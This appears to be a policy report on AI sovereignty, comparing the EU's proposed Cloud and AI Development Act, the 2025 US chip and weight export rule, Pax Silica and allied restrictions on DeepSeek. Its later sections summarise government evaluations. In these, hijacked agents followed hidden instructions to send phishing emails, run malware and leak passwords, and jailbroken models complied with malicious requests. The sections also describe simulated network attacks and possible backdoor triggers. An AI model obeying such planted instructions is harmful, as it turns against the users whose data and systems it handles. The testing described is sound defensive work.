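| 1 | The provider, then usually a national authority | Yes, if the provider is established in the EU | None, but the provider must show state-of-the-art security |
| 2 | An independent auditor, then a national authority | Yes, if the provider prevents foreign access to data and foreign disruption | At least "substantial" |
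| 3 | An independent auditor, then a national authority | Only if the Commission has approved the owner's country | At least "substantial" |
| 4 | An independent auditor, then a national authority | No | "High" |

Every level normally requires customers' data to stay in the EU. From level 2 upwards, nobody may use the data to train an AI system that a foreign company operates. Levels 3 and 4 also require staff to be EU citizens. Even level 1 excludes a foreign-owned provider if its home country makes companies report software flaws to the government before attackers are known to have exploited them. This exclusion looks aimed at China, which has such a rule.

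Level 2 seems open to American providers, but the CLOUD Act makes it hard for them to show that they can prevent foreign access. Customer-held encryption keys could solve this more easily for stored files than for live prompts, so an American company might qualify for file storage but not for a chatbot.

A European company could instead run an American model on its own servers, if the developer agreed to hand over the weights. It is unclear whether this would satisfy level 4, which bars foreign companies from controlling the design and development of the software. EU law defines software as computer code, which may not cover weights. Level 4 would exclude American models if weights count as software. Otherwise, a government office could run its most sensitive work on a model that only an American company knows how to update.

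William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* points out that a provider's level will depend more on its corporate structure and home country than on its engineering. This is mostly intentional, because the levels are meant to measure exposure to foreign governments.

### Which allies could qualify

CADA leaves room for allies at level 3. The Commission could approve a country if the EU has recognised its data protection as adequate, if it opens its cloud market and public contracts to European providers, and if its laws meet several conditions. The country must not be able to force a provider to interrupt its service or to apply sanctions that European law does not accept, and it must not have measures that "impede the provision of state-of-the-art technologies".

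The United States would struggle to qualify. The CLOUD Act may conflict with the EU's conditions for access to non-personal data, and a government that has just cut off foreign access to an AI model can hardly claim to have no measures for doing so. If Latombe wins, the United States would also lose its recognition for data protection. Other allies might have trouble too, because many governments have export controls or emergency powers over communications. Few countries will qualify if the Commission reads the conditions strictly, but if it reads them loosely, approval will depend partly on the EU's relations with the country concerned.

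Inside the EU, the proposal uses mutual recognition. A provider applies in its home country, where the national authority has 60 days to assess the evidence. Other member states then have 60 days to object. If none do, the decision applies throughout the EU. If they can't settle an objection, the Commission decides. The US-EU aviation agreement has no comparable arbiter. EU states can accept one because they already share a legislature and a court.

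Member states would have more say over where to use each level. Every two years they would assess which public services need level 2, 3 or 4, while ordinary offices could use level 1. France could then ask for level 4 where Ireland would accept level 2. This might remove much of the old dispute, which was about applying one set of conditions to everyone. But the Commission could overrule a government that chose an unsuitable level.

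Public bodies could also make exceptions when no adequate recognised service exists or the cost would be disproportionate. For frontier AI, these exceptions could matter more than the levels, because an agency that wants the strongest model may well argue that no European provider offers anything comparable. The rule would then have little effect where Europe's dependence is greatest.

### How far the proposals have got

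CADA is not yet law, and both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have to agree to it. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing updated on 18 November, lists it as legislation in progress. Parliament has a draft report, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*. The law would apply one year after it entered into force, so it is unlikely to bind buyers before 2028.

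The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) includes a negative second opinion on the Commission's study of the proposal's likely effects. The board, which checks the quality of such studies within the Commission, later allowed the proposal to go ahead. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) lists the sovereignty levels among the likely main points of conflict between Parliament and the Council.

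The arguments are much the same as those over EUCS. In June the American-backed trade group CCIA called the proposal discriminatory and warned that it would split the market (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). In October the group publicised a study that put the cost at €115 billion, six times the Commission's estimate (Peters, 2026, *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag*). CCIA represents companies that would lose business, so its figure deserves some caution. But replacing a large agency's cloud provider is certainly expensive, and the Commission has its own reasons to prefer a low estimate.

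Connect Europe (2026), the association of European telecom operators, welcomes the shared criteria and wants requirements that are "ambitious but proportionate". It is less supportive of extending them to private companies that run critical services, including some of its own members.

Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, makes the opposite complaint, that the law would probably preserve the status quo. Irion argues that the Commission describes dependence on foreign companies as a sovereignty problem but treats it as an information security problem. An agency could identify its risks, buy an approved service and remain just as dependent. Irion would rather use public contracts to develop open-source European alternatives. That might do more to increase supply in the long run, but it would not help a hospital that needs to choose a provider this year.

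The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that governments and regulated industries have begun to consider sovereignty when they award cloud contracts. If each writes its own criteria before CADA takes effect, providers will face more of the variation that CADA is supposed to reduce.

In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that would give the EU new powers over risky foreign suppliers of digital technology and is meant to speed up the writing of certificates. The revision was still a proposal in June, when the Commission promised that work on EUCS "will resume". Under the plan, EUCS would cover technical security, while the revised Act would deal with risky suppliers and CADA with foreign control of cloud services.

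### One certificate or two

There is a good case for a single certificate. A patient whose medical records leak may not care whether a hacker or a foreign court obtained them. A busy hospital manager who sees "high" on a security certificate might assume that it covers both dangers. France and DIGITAL SME were right that foreign legal access can threaten confidentiality.

However, the two kinds of protection need different evidence. An engineer can test whether a service encrypts its files properly, while a lawyer has to work out who owns the provider and which courts have power over it. A service can also lose one protection while keeping the other, for example when a merger puts a European provider under American control or a bad software update ruins the service's security.

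A combined grade could also mislead buyers. Under CADA, a European-owned service could reach level 3 with a "substantial" security certificate, while an American-owned service with a "high" certificate stayed at level 2 or below. The European service would be better protected from American courts but perhaps easier to hack, and a buyer should be able to see both differences.

Allies can also share a security certificate much more easily than one that includes sovereignty requirements. An American laboratory could check a provider's encryption for a European government, which could audit the laboratory or repeat some of its tests. But the laboratory could not usefully promise that Congress will never pass another law like the CLOUD Act. If a certificate required both the tests and that promise, an American provider could not earn it even with perfect test results, and there would be little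 point in recognising the laboratory's work.

Separate certificates for security and sovereignty therefore seem better. It makes sense for the sovereignty certificate to require good security, because local ownership does little to protect data if the system is easy to break into, but the security certificate should not require local ownership. CADA roughly follows this design, but from level 2 upwards it relies on an EU security certificate that does not exist yet. Until it does, providers would use national certificates where available, such as France's SecNumCloud, and other evidence elsewhere.

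Separating sovereignty rules from the security certificate has better prospects now than in 2024, when ENISA took the headquarters rules out of EUCS and offered France nothing in return. CADA would put similar rules into another law. But if EUCS came first, France could lose SecNumCloud before CADA's new levels were ready, so it has a reason to delay EUCS until CADA is adopted. The EU could avoid this by letting national labels keep their sovereignty rules during the transition.

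Eastland could apply the same separation to Heron. It could accept Northland's tests of whether the model helps with cyberattacks, and separately require hospitals to use a copy that an Eastland company runs. Hospitals could meet the second requirement only if the developer and Northland agreed to release the weights.

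## The 2025 US rule on exporting chips and model weights to allies

An ally that wants to run a closed American model on its own machines needs the weights, and usually American-designed chips as well. In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule set conditions for exporting advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and, for the first time, for exporting the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration dropped it four months later, before companies had to comply. It is still a useful case because it put close allies in different groups and offered some of them more chips if they adopted American security conditions.

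### Three groups of countries

The bureau, which is part of the US Commerce Department, sorted the world into three groups, often called tiers.

| Group | Countries | Advanced chips | Controlled model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured | 18 allies | No licence for companies based in these countries | No licence for companies based in these countries |
| Middle | Most other countries, including Poland, India and Israel | Licence for larger orders, up to a national cap | Licence needed, normally refused |
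| Excluded | Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, plus Macau | Licence normally refused | Licence normally refused |

The 18 favoured allies were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

Each country in the middle group had a cap of 790 million points of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training frontier models at the time, scores about 15,800, so the cap equalled roughly 50,000 H100s.

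Small orders did not count towards the cap. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025), one customer could receive chips totalling 26.9 million points a year without a licence. That is about 1,700 H100s, which is enough for a university but far too few to train a frontier model.

Governments and companies willing to accept American conditions and supervision could get more chips than the basic caps allowed. A government that aligned its export controls and technology security with those of the United States could double its country's cap. A data-centre operator from the middle group could apply to buy the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years if it met American security standards. An operator from a favoured country could apply to place up to 7 percent of its worldwide AI computing in any one middle-group country.

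### The control on model weights

The framework controlled unpublished model weights if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. Few if any public models had reached this threshold by January 2025. At 40 percent of their top speed, 50,000 H100s would need about two months for that much training, so a middle-group country could in principle have trained such a model without exceeding its chip cap.

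The control did not apply to open-weight models, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes. An export licence achieves little once anyone can download the weights. The framework also left out closed models weaker than the best open ones, since a foreign buyer could download a better open model instead.

A computing threshold is convenient because a developer can count the operations before anyone tests the model, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a fixed threshold misses more and more of the models officials worry about. Test results would be a better basis for a licence, but the allies had not agreed on any tests the bureau could have used.

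The control also covered only copies of the weights, not remote access.

### An order from Germany and an order from Poland

Under the framework, a supplier could have shipped 10,000 H100s to a German cloud company without a licence. The same order from a Polish company would have needed one, because it was about six times the small-order allowance. American officials would normally have approved it, but it would have used a fifth of Poland's three-year cap.

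Building its data centre in Berlin would not have exempted the Polish company, because the exemption also depended on where the parent company had its headquarters. The German company could not have freely resold its chips to a customer in Kraków either. The resale would have been an ordinary sale within the single market under EU law, but a new export requiring its own licence under American law. The German company could, however, have applied for approval to build in Poland, and might have found it easier to expand there than a Polish rival would.

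If an American developer had agreed to give both companies a copy of a closed model above the threshold, it could have sent the German company's copy without a licence. It would have had to apply for a licence to send the Polish company's copy, and would probably have been refused. A Polish hospital could still have used the model through servers in Germany or the United States, but without that licence it would have had no Polish-held copy to fall back on if its access were switched off.

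The framework covered some weights produced abroad with American-controlled chips, so it might even have applied to a model that the Polish company trained itself.

### The Commission's objection

The European Commission objected on the day the United States announced the rule. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen and trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about limits on chip exports to some member states and their companies. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk, and should be able to buy American chips without limits.

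Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were on the favoured list. Poland was not, although it is in NATO and hosts thousands of American troops. The split also threatened the Commission's February 2025 proposal for "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. A gigafactory in Portugal would have needed at least twice as many chips as the country's ordinary cap allowed, so the operator or the Portuguese government would first have had to meet US conditions.

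The United States had some basis for treating EU member states differently. The EU has common rules on exporting sensitive goods, but national authorities issue the licences and enforce the rules, and some probably do this better than others. If smugglers look for the least careful ally, the United States has a reason to care about each country's controls. But the list came without an assessment of each country, so Poland could not tell what it would have to change to join it.

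The bureau had used a clearer method in September 2024 for some quantum computers and chip-making equipment. A country that adopted equivalent export controls could receive many of these items without a licence, and Poland could work towards that by changing its own law. Under the diffusion framework, matching American controls would have doubled Poland's cap but not guaranteed it a place among the 18.

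### The industry's case and the government's defence

American companies mostly complained about lost business. Nvidia said officials had drafted the rule in secret and that it would weaken American leadership in AI. Oracle warned the rule would hand much of the world market to Chinese competitors.

This warning was probably overstated in the short run, because China could not supply many chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the bureau under President Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The companies had a better case in the long run, because a government that expects to run short of American chips has a reason to help a Chinese supplier grow.

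Companies disagreed about the rule. Microsoft wanted to drop the caps but keep the security requirements for data centres. Anthropic supported the rule and asked the government to lower the number of chips that a customer in the middle group of countries could buy without a licence.

The bureau defended the rule mainly on security grounds. It cited intelligence assessments that AI could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who described the rule as a way to keep the most advanced AI from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partner countries.

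Microsoft's proposal addresses much of this. If a Polish data centre is well guarded and its operator reports who uses it, a national cap adds little protection against theft. But the caps also served to keep most of the world's AI computing in the United States and a few close allies. For example, an American operator that wanted the broadest approval had to keep at least half of its AI computing in the United States. This is a reasonable goal for a government, but it is harder than theft prevention to present to the excluded allies as a shared security measure.

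### Repeal and separate deals

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". It told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Older controls on selling chips to China stayed in force.

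Gibson Dunn told clients in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (January 2025) that the concerns behind the framework would continue to motivate Trump officials. The new administration dropped the caps, but in June 2026 it cut off foreign access to named Anthropic models, a restriction the framework had not included.

In the meantime the administration negotiated with countries one at a time. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The framework's ordinary cap for the Emirates would have been about 50,000 H100s over three years. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to two companies, one from the Emirates and one from Saudi Arabia. Each could buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer chips if it met security and reporting requirements.

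Separate deals can fit each country's circumstances and spare allies the insult of a published ranking. But a country with less money or influence than the Emirates has no published standard to meet or cap to count on, and may learn only later that a neighbour got better terms.

### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies propose complete packages for particular countries, and each package includes chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The companies must obey American export controls, but the buyer's government does not have to write those controls into its own law.

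The order's stated aims include reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. For a country with few data centres, a financed package might be the quickest way to get good AI services. But it would make the country dependent on American companies, and so on American law, for everything from the chips to the applications. A buyer that cared about data sovereignty would want to negotiate for its own copy of the weights and the right to change suppliers.

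### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led alliance meant to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and software. Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains* lists its founders as Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They signed a declaration in December 2025 and promised joint projects, shared investment and safeguards for sensitive technology.

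Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the initiative, has been open about its commercial side. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he said that the United States must make American-led systems "the global default", and complained that opponents use other countries' dependency "as a leash". Some Europeans worry about depending on the United States for the same reason.

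The Netherlands attended the launch of Pax Silica in December without signing, then joined in June 2026 along with the EU and Germany. Its position matters because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips. The Government of the Netherlands (2026) dates the announcement to 23 July, but this must be a mistake for June, because Tao (2026) had already reported the accession on 25 June in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*. Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said membership would strengthen the country's trading position and economic security.

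Tao's article, in a Chinese state newspaper, cites Euronews on French criticism that the initiative was an attempt to "colonize Europe". It also reports that the European Commission confirmed the declaration is a political statement and not legally binding. This partly answers the French criticism, since the EU can join and still pass its own sovereignty rules for cloud services. But for the same reason, the Dutch got no enforceable right to American chips or models.

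By the summer the Pax Silica alliance had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Critics call it unfocused and point out that Canada is missing. Canada was one of the 18 allies favoured by the 2025 rule, while India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the Emirates, all members of Pax Silica, were not. The US government now seems to choose partners more for what they can supply or invest than for how closely their export controls match its own.

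In March 2026 the State Department announced that it planned to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. The system would compare shipping records and customs declarations to find suspicious shipments, and give trusted shippers faster treatment. If it works, it could help countries catch smuggled chips without first agreeing on identical export laws.

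### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with nine other members of Pax Silica: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Five of the nine had been in the framework's middle group, and none is in the EU.

Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), drawing on the State Department's press release, describes two categories of things the signatories agreed they want to protect. The first is sensitive technology, including software, components and know-how whose theft could give a hostile actor a military or economic advantage. Model weights seem to fit this description. The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and digital platforms, and the data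 that flows through them.

The declaration proposes five working groups on innovation policy, the use of AI in major industries, supply chains, secure hubs for trade and investment, and security. It also calls on governments to enforce their national policies on sensitive technology more strongly, but does not ask them to adopt the same policies.

The declaration creates no trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The signatories also have not agreed on a common list of controlled technologies or on binding joint limits on exports to China, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The report adds that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign later that week.

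Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that European governments objected to the draft's vague definitions and to the term "superintelligence", and feared for their freedom to regulate. Vague definitions make a declaration easier to sign, but signatories could later interpret them differently. For example, the text treats unauthorised exposure of data as a danger without naming China. A French official could take this to include an American court order for data held in Paris, which Washington surely did not intend.

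### Which of these bind allies to the same controls

None of these arrangements requires allied governments to adopt the same export controls. The diffusion framework came closest, and its conditions would have applied to anyone who exported or resold the controlled chips, including companies in allied countries. But the conditions were American law, and the allies had no vote on them. A government that aligned its own controls with American ones could have received a larger cap, while one that declined would have kept the smaller one.

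Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration give allies more of a say but commit them to much less. Britain and Japan have signed both, but each still decides under its own law whether a company needs a licence to export chip-making equipment. If Japan refuses a sale, neither declaration stops a British supplier from making that sale instead. To close that gap, the working groups would have to agree on a list of controlled items, and each government would then have to put it into national law.

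## DeepSeek: different restrictions on the same model

The diffusion framework limited what American companies could export. Allied governments also restrict imported AI, and in early 2025 many of them had to judge the same Chinese product at once. DeepSeek had released R1, a cheap model that worried investors in American AI. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, erasing about $600 billion in market value, according to Benzinga. Within three weeks Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had all restricted DeepSeek, but their restrictions differed in what they covered.

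DeepSeek's app and website send prompts to the company, which stores them in China. DeepSeek also publishes its model's weights, so a hospital with suitable computers can download the model and run it without sending DeepSeek any data.

| Government | Date | Ground | What it restricted | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | Data protection | DeepSeek's use of data about people in Italy | The order has no end date |
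| Taiwan | Early February 2025 | National security | Use in government ministries | No repeal reported |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | National security | Use on federal government systems and devices | Still listed in August 2026 |
| South Korea | 15 February 2025 | Data protection | New downloads of the app | Downloads resumed on 28 April 2025 |
| Germany | 27 June 2025 | Data protection | Nothing directly: regulators reported the app to Apple and Google | Decision left to the stores |
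| United States | From early 2025 | National security, then also model safety | State action, federal inquiries and published tests | CAISI tests new Chinese models as they appear |

### Data protection in Italy, South Korea and Germany

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025, got a reply on the 29th and issued its order on the 30th (*Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025). DeepSeek had replied that it was not in the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian stores and was not subject to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. But people in Italy could still use the website, and the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.

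The Italian authority found that DeepSeek had not properly explained what it did with personal data or its legal basis for doing so. The company's privacy policy was only in English, it had no representative in the EU, and it stored data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires. None of these findings concerned the model's behaviour. The authority ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy while the investigation continued.

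South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission negotiated instead. Fortune (2025) reported that it recommended DeepSeek suspend the app while fixing it, and DeepSeek agreed. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. According to The Asia Business Daily, the commission had inspected six large AI services the year before, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, so it had already used this procedure on American companies.

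Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that the inspection found DeepSeek had passed the data of about 1.5 million Korean users to three companies in China and one in the United States. One of the recipients, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, also received the text of users' prompts. DeepSeek said this was meant to improve the service, and stopped sending the prompts on 10 April, according to a Reuters report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. During the inspection, DeepSeek also added age checks and let users keep their prompts out of training.

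The commission then told DeepSeek to establish a legal basis for sending data abroad and to delete the prompts it had already transferred, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). Downloads resumed on 28 April, with a new privacy policy in Korean. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations only in part.

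Korean users seem to have gained more from the suspension than Italians did from their order. The suspension lasted about ten weeks and ended with better privacy protections, whereas DeepSeek had told Italy that its law did not apply. But the Korean approach works only if the company wants to stay in the market. It also lets data go to China once the company has a proper legal basis, which would not satisfy a government that fears the Chinese state.

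In Germany, the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) relied on Article 46(1) of the GDPR, which requires safeguards when a company sends personal data to a country whose privacy law the EU has not recognised as adequate. On 6 May, the commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German stores or make its data transfers lawful. DeepSeek did neither, so on 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. Regulators from three other German states joined the notice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Commissioner issued a notice to Apple and Google*.

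Such a notice requires the stores to review the app but not to remove it. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this makes Apple and Google judge complicated privacy disputes, and that an app could become "illegal" in one EU country and stay available in another. DeepSeek's treatment already differed between countries in this way. Regulators in a dozen EU countries, including Germany, opened inquiries after Italy's order, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), and the EU's joint data protection board widened its ChatGPT task force to coordinate them. Although all of these regulators apply the GDPR, Italy stopped the service in two days, while Berlin was still asking the app stores for help five months later.

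### National security in Australia, Taiwan and the United States

Australia required federal bodies to remove DeepSeek and block access to it, but private citizens and companies could keep using it. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* reports that Stephanie Foster, the head of the Home Affairs department, decided on the advice of intelligence agencies that DeepSeek posed "an unacceptable level of security risk". The reason was that DeepSeek collects a lot of data, which a foreign government could demand in ways that conflict with Australian law. Australia did not accuse DeepSeek of breaking a privacy law. The South Australian government gives the same reason in its own ruling.

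Australia's objection is harder for DeepSeek to address than Korea's, because changing the app would not alter the company's exposure to Chinese law. This helps explain why Korea's restriction ended while Australia's remained. The Australian Government still listed the direction in August 2026, alongside a similar one against the Russian security company Kaspersky.

Taiwan barred DeepSeek from its ministries in early February, also citing security. *Chinese AI Software DeepSeek Banned on Australian Government Devices* lists Texas among the governments that had already cracked down on DeepSeek. Benzinga reported that the US federal government looked into whether the company had got round American technology controls and whether it threatened national security. The US then published tests of the model itself, which the other governments had not done.

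### CAISI's tests of September 2025

CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results. According to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), CAISI ran the downloaded weights rather than DeepSeek's own service. The results therefore apply to anyone who hosts the model domestically.

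One set of tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in the emails, websites or files that an AI agent reads as part of its work. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In the simulation they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. NIST's announcement gives this ratio but not the underlying rates, so it does not show how often a typical agent would fail.

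CAISI also sent the models plainly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of these requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

In the remaining results, the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. On 190 politically sensitive questions, which iHLS describes, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. GPT-5-mini cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance.

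The tests do not support Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's conclusion that they showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". He presented the evaluation as "American vs. adversary AI", but CAISI had not compared any French, Korean or British model, and a weakness in DeepSeek is not evidence about them. President Trump's AI Action Plan had also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and look for foreign influence in them, so an ally could reasonably wonder how CAISI chose its questions.

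The framing is a poor reason to dismiss the measurements, though, because CAISI has since published results favourable to Chinese developers. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) found that the new DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing its finding from the year before. CAISI also estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks suggested two months. CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

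### Chinese open-weight models in 2026

DeepSeek soon had strong Chinese competitors. In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. Its overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025.

GLM-5.2 also did much better than DeepSeek's 2025 models on security. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and none worked. An automated system that kept inventing new attacks had more success, but GLM-5.2 resisted it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed American ones. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks on known software flaws without stating a malicious purpose. It also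 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

In these safeguard tests, CAISI left on the filters that American companies put around their models, and tested the Chinese models without any. This matches what a customer would get by buying an American service or downloading Chinese weights. It is a less fair comparison of the models themselves, because a careful hospital could put its own filters around GLM-5.2.

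The first joint allied test of a Chinese model followed in July, when Britain's AISI worked with CAISI to assess Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulation of a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours to carry out on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The network had no defenders, so the result does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run company.

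Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed. In October it launched a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). AISI still found that the model did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three harder simulated networks. AISI called it the first open-weight model to reach that level (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). It reported this after the weights had become public in November.

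AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models trailed closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A government that restricts a closed American model because of its hacking skills can therefore expect a downloadable Chinese model with similar skills within a year.

### Which objections survive local hosting

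Most of Italy's objections to DeepSeek would no longer apply if an Italian hospital ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers and blocked the model from contacting the internet. Patients' notes would stay in the hospital, so the Chinese government could not make DeepSeek hand them over. The hospital would have to explain and justify its use of the data, as it would with any other software. DeepSeek also could not cut off the service. If the hospital rented servers from an American cloud company instead, the worry would be that American courts could order that company to hand over the data.

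Hijacking remains a danger because it depends on how the model responds to what it reads. If the hospital lets an agent open its email, an instruction hidden in a message could still make the agent delete records. The hospital can reduce this risk by choosing a model that better resists such instructions and by limiting what the agent may do.

A locally hosted DeepSeek model will also still help attackers, and local hosting increases the risk because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards entirely. This is little reason to bar the hospital from using the model, since the danger comes from criminals who download the same weights, not from doctors, and banning DeepSeek from hospitals does not stop those criminals.

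Political bias stays in the weights too, but how much of it users see depends on their language. CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in late 2025 and found that it agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Taiwan therefore has more reason to worry than Australia, and it could not rely on an ally's tests if they were only in English. The bias also matters more in a school than in a hospital that uses the model to summarise blood tests.

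A developer might also have trained a model to misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. Testers can search for such a backdoor, but proving that none exists is very hard. NIST's summary of the DeepSeek tests does not report one, though an army might still reasonably refuse to use the model because of the risk.

The 2025 restrictions only partly follow these distinctions. Italy's order covers only the DeepSeek service, so the hospital's own copy falls outside it. Australian rules may cover both the service and local copies. The Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* applies to everything that DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly", which could well include downloaded weights. The WA Government (2025) specifies that its ban does not extend to other AI products. An office in Western Australia might therefore have to delete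 a DeepSeek model from a disconnected computer, while only the state's general policies on AI and on sending data offshore would restrict its staff's use of another Chinese company's app.

### If the allies had all copied one ban

An identical ban across Europe, Korea and Australia in January 2025 would have put more pressure on DeepSeek than Italy's action alone. DeepSeek could respond to Italy by leaving the Italian app stores because it lost little by doing so, and its app was still in German stores in May. Leaving all those markets together would have been much harder. An identical ban would also have let small countries without their own testers act as quickly as Italy did.

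The result would have depended on which ban the allies copied. Australia's would have protected government data everywhere but left the app unchanged for private users, including the 1.5 million in Korea. Italy's would have covered private users but not the weights, and DeepSeek might have had little reason to make the improvements Korea obtained. Neither ban would have applied to Z.ai or Moonshot, whose models overtook DeepSeek's in 2026, so the allies would have had to agree on a new ban for each company. They could have banned all Chinese models instead, but then the hospital would have lost a cheap model it could run privately.

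### If the allies had shared a standard

The Korean inspection comes close to what a shared standard for apps could look like. The commission planned to turn its findings into a checklist for foreign AI developers. Allies could have asked any chatbot company, Chinese or American, to disclose where it sends prompts, let users opt out of training, check their ages and publish its policy in the local language. Each regulator could then have enforced these requirements under its own law.

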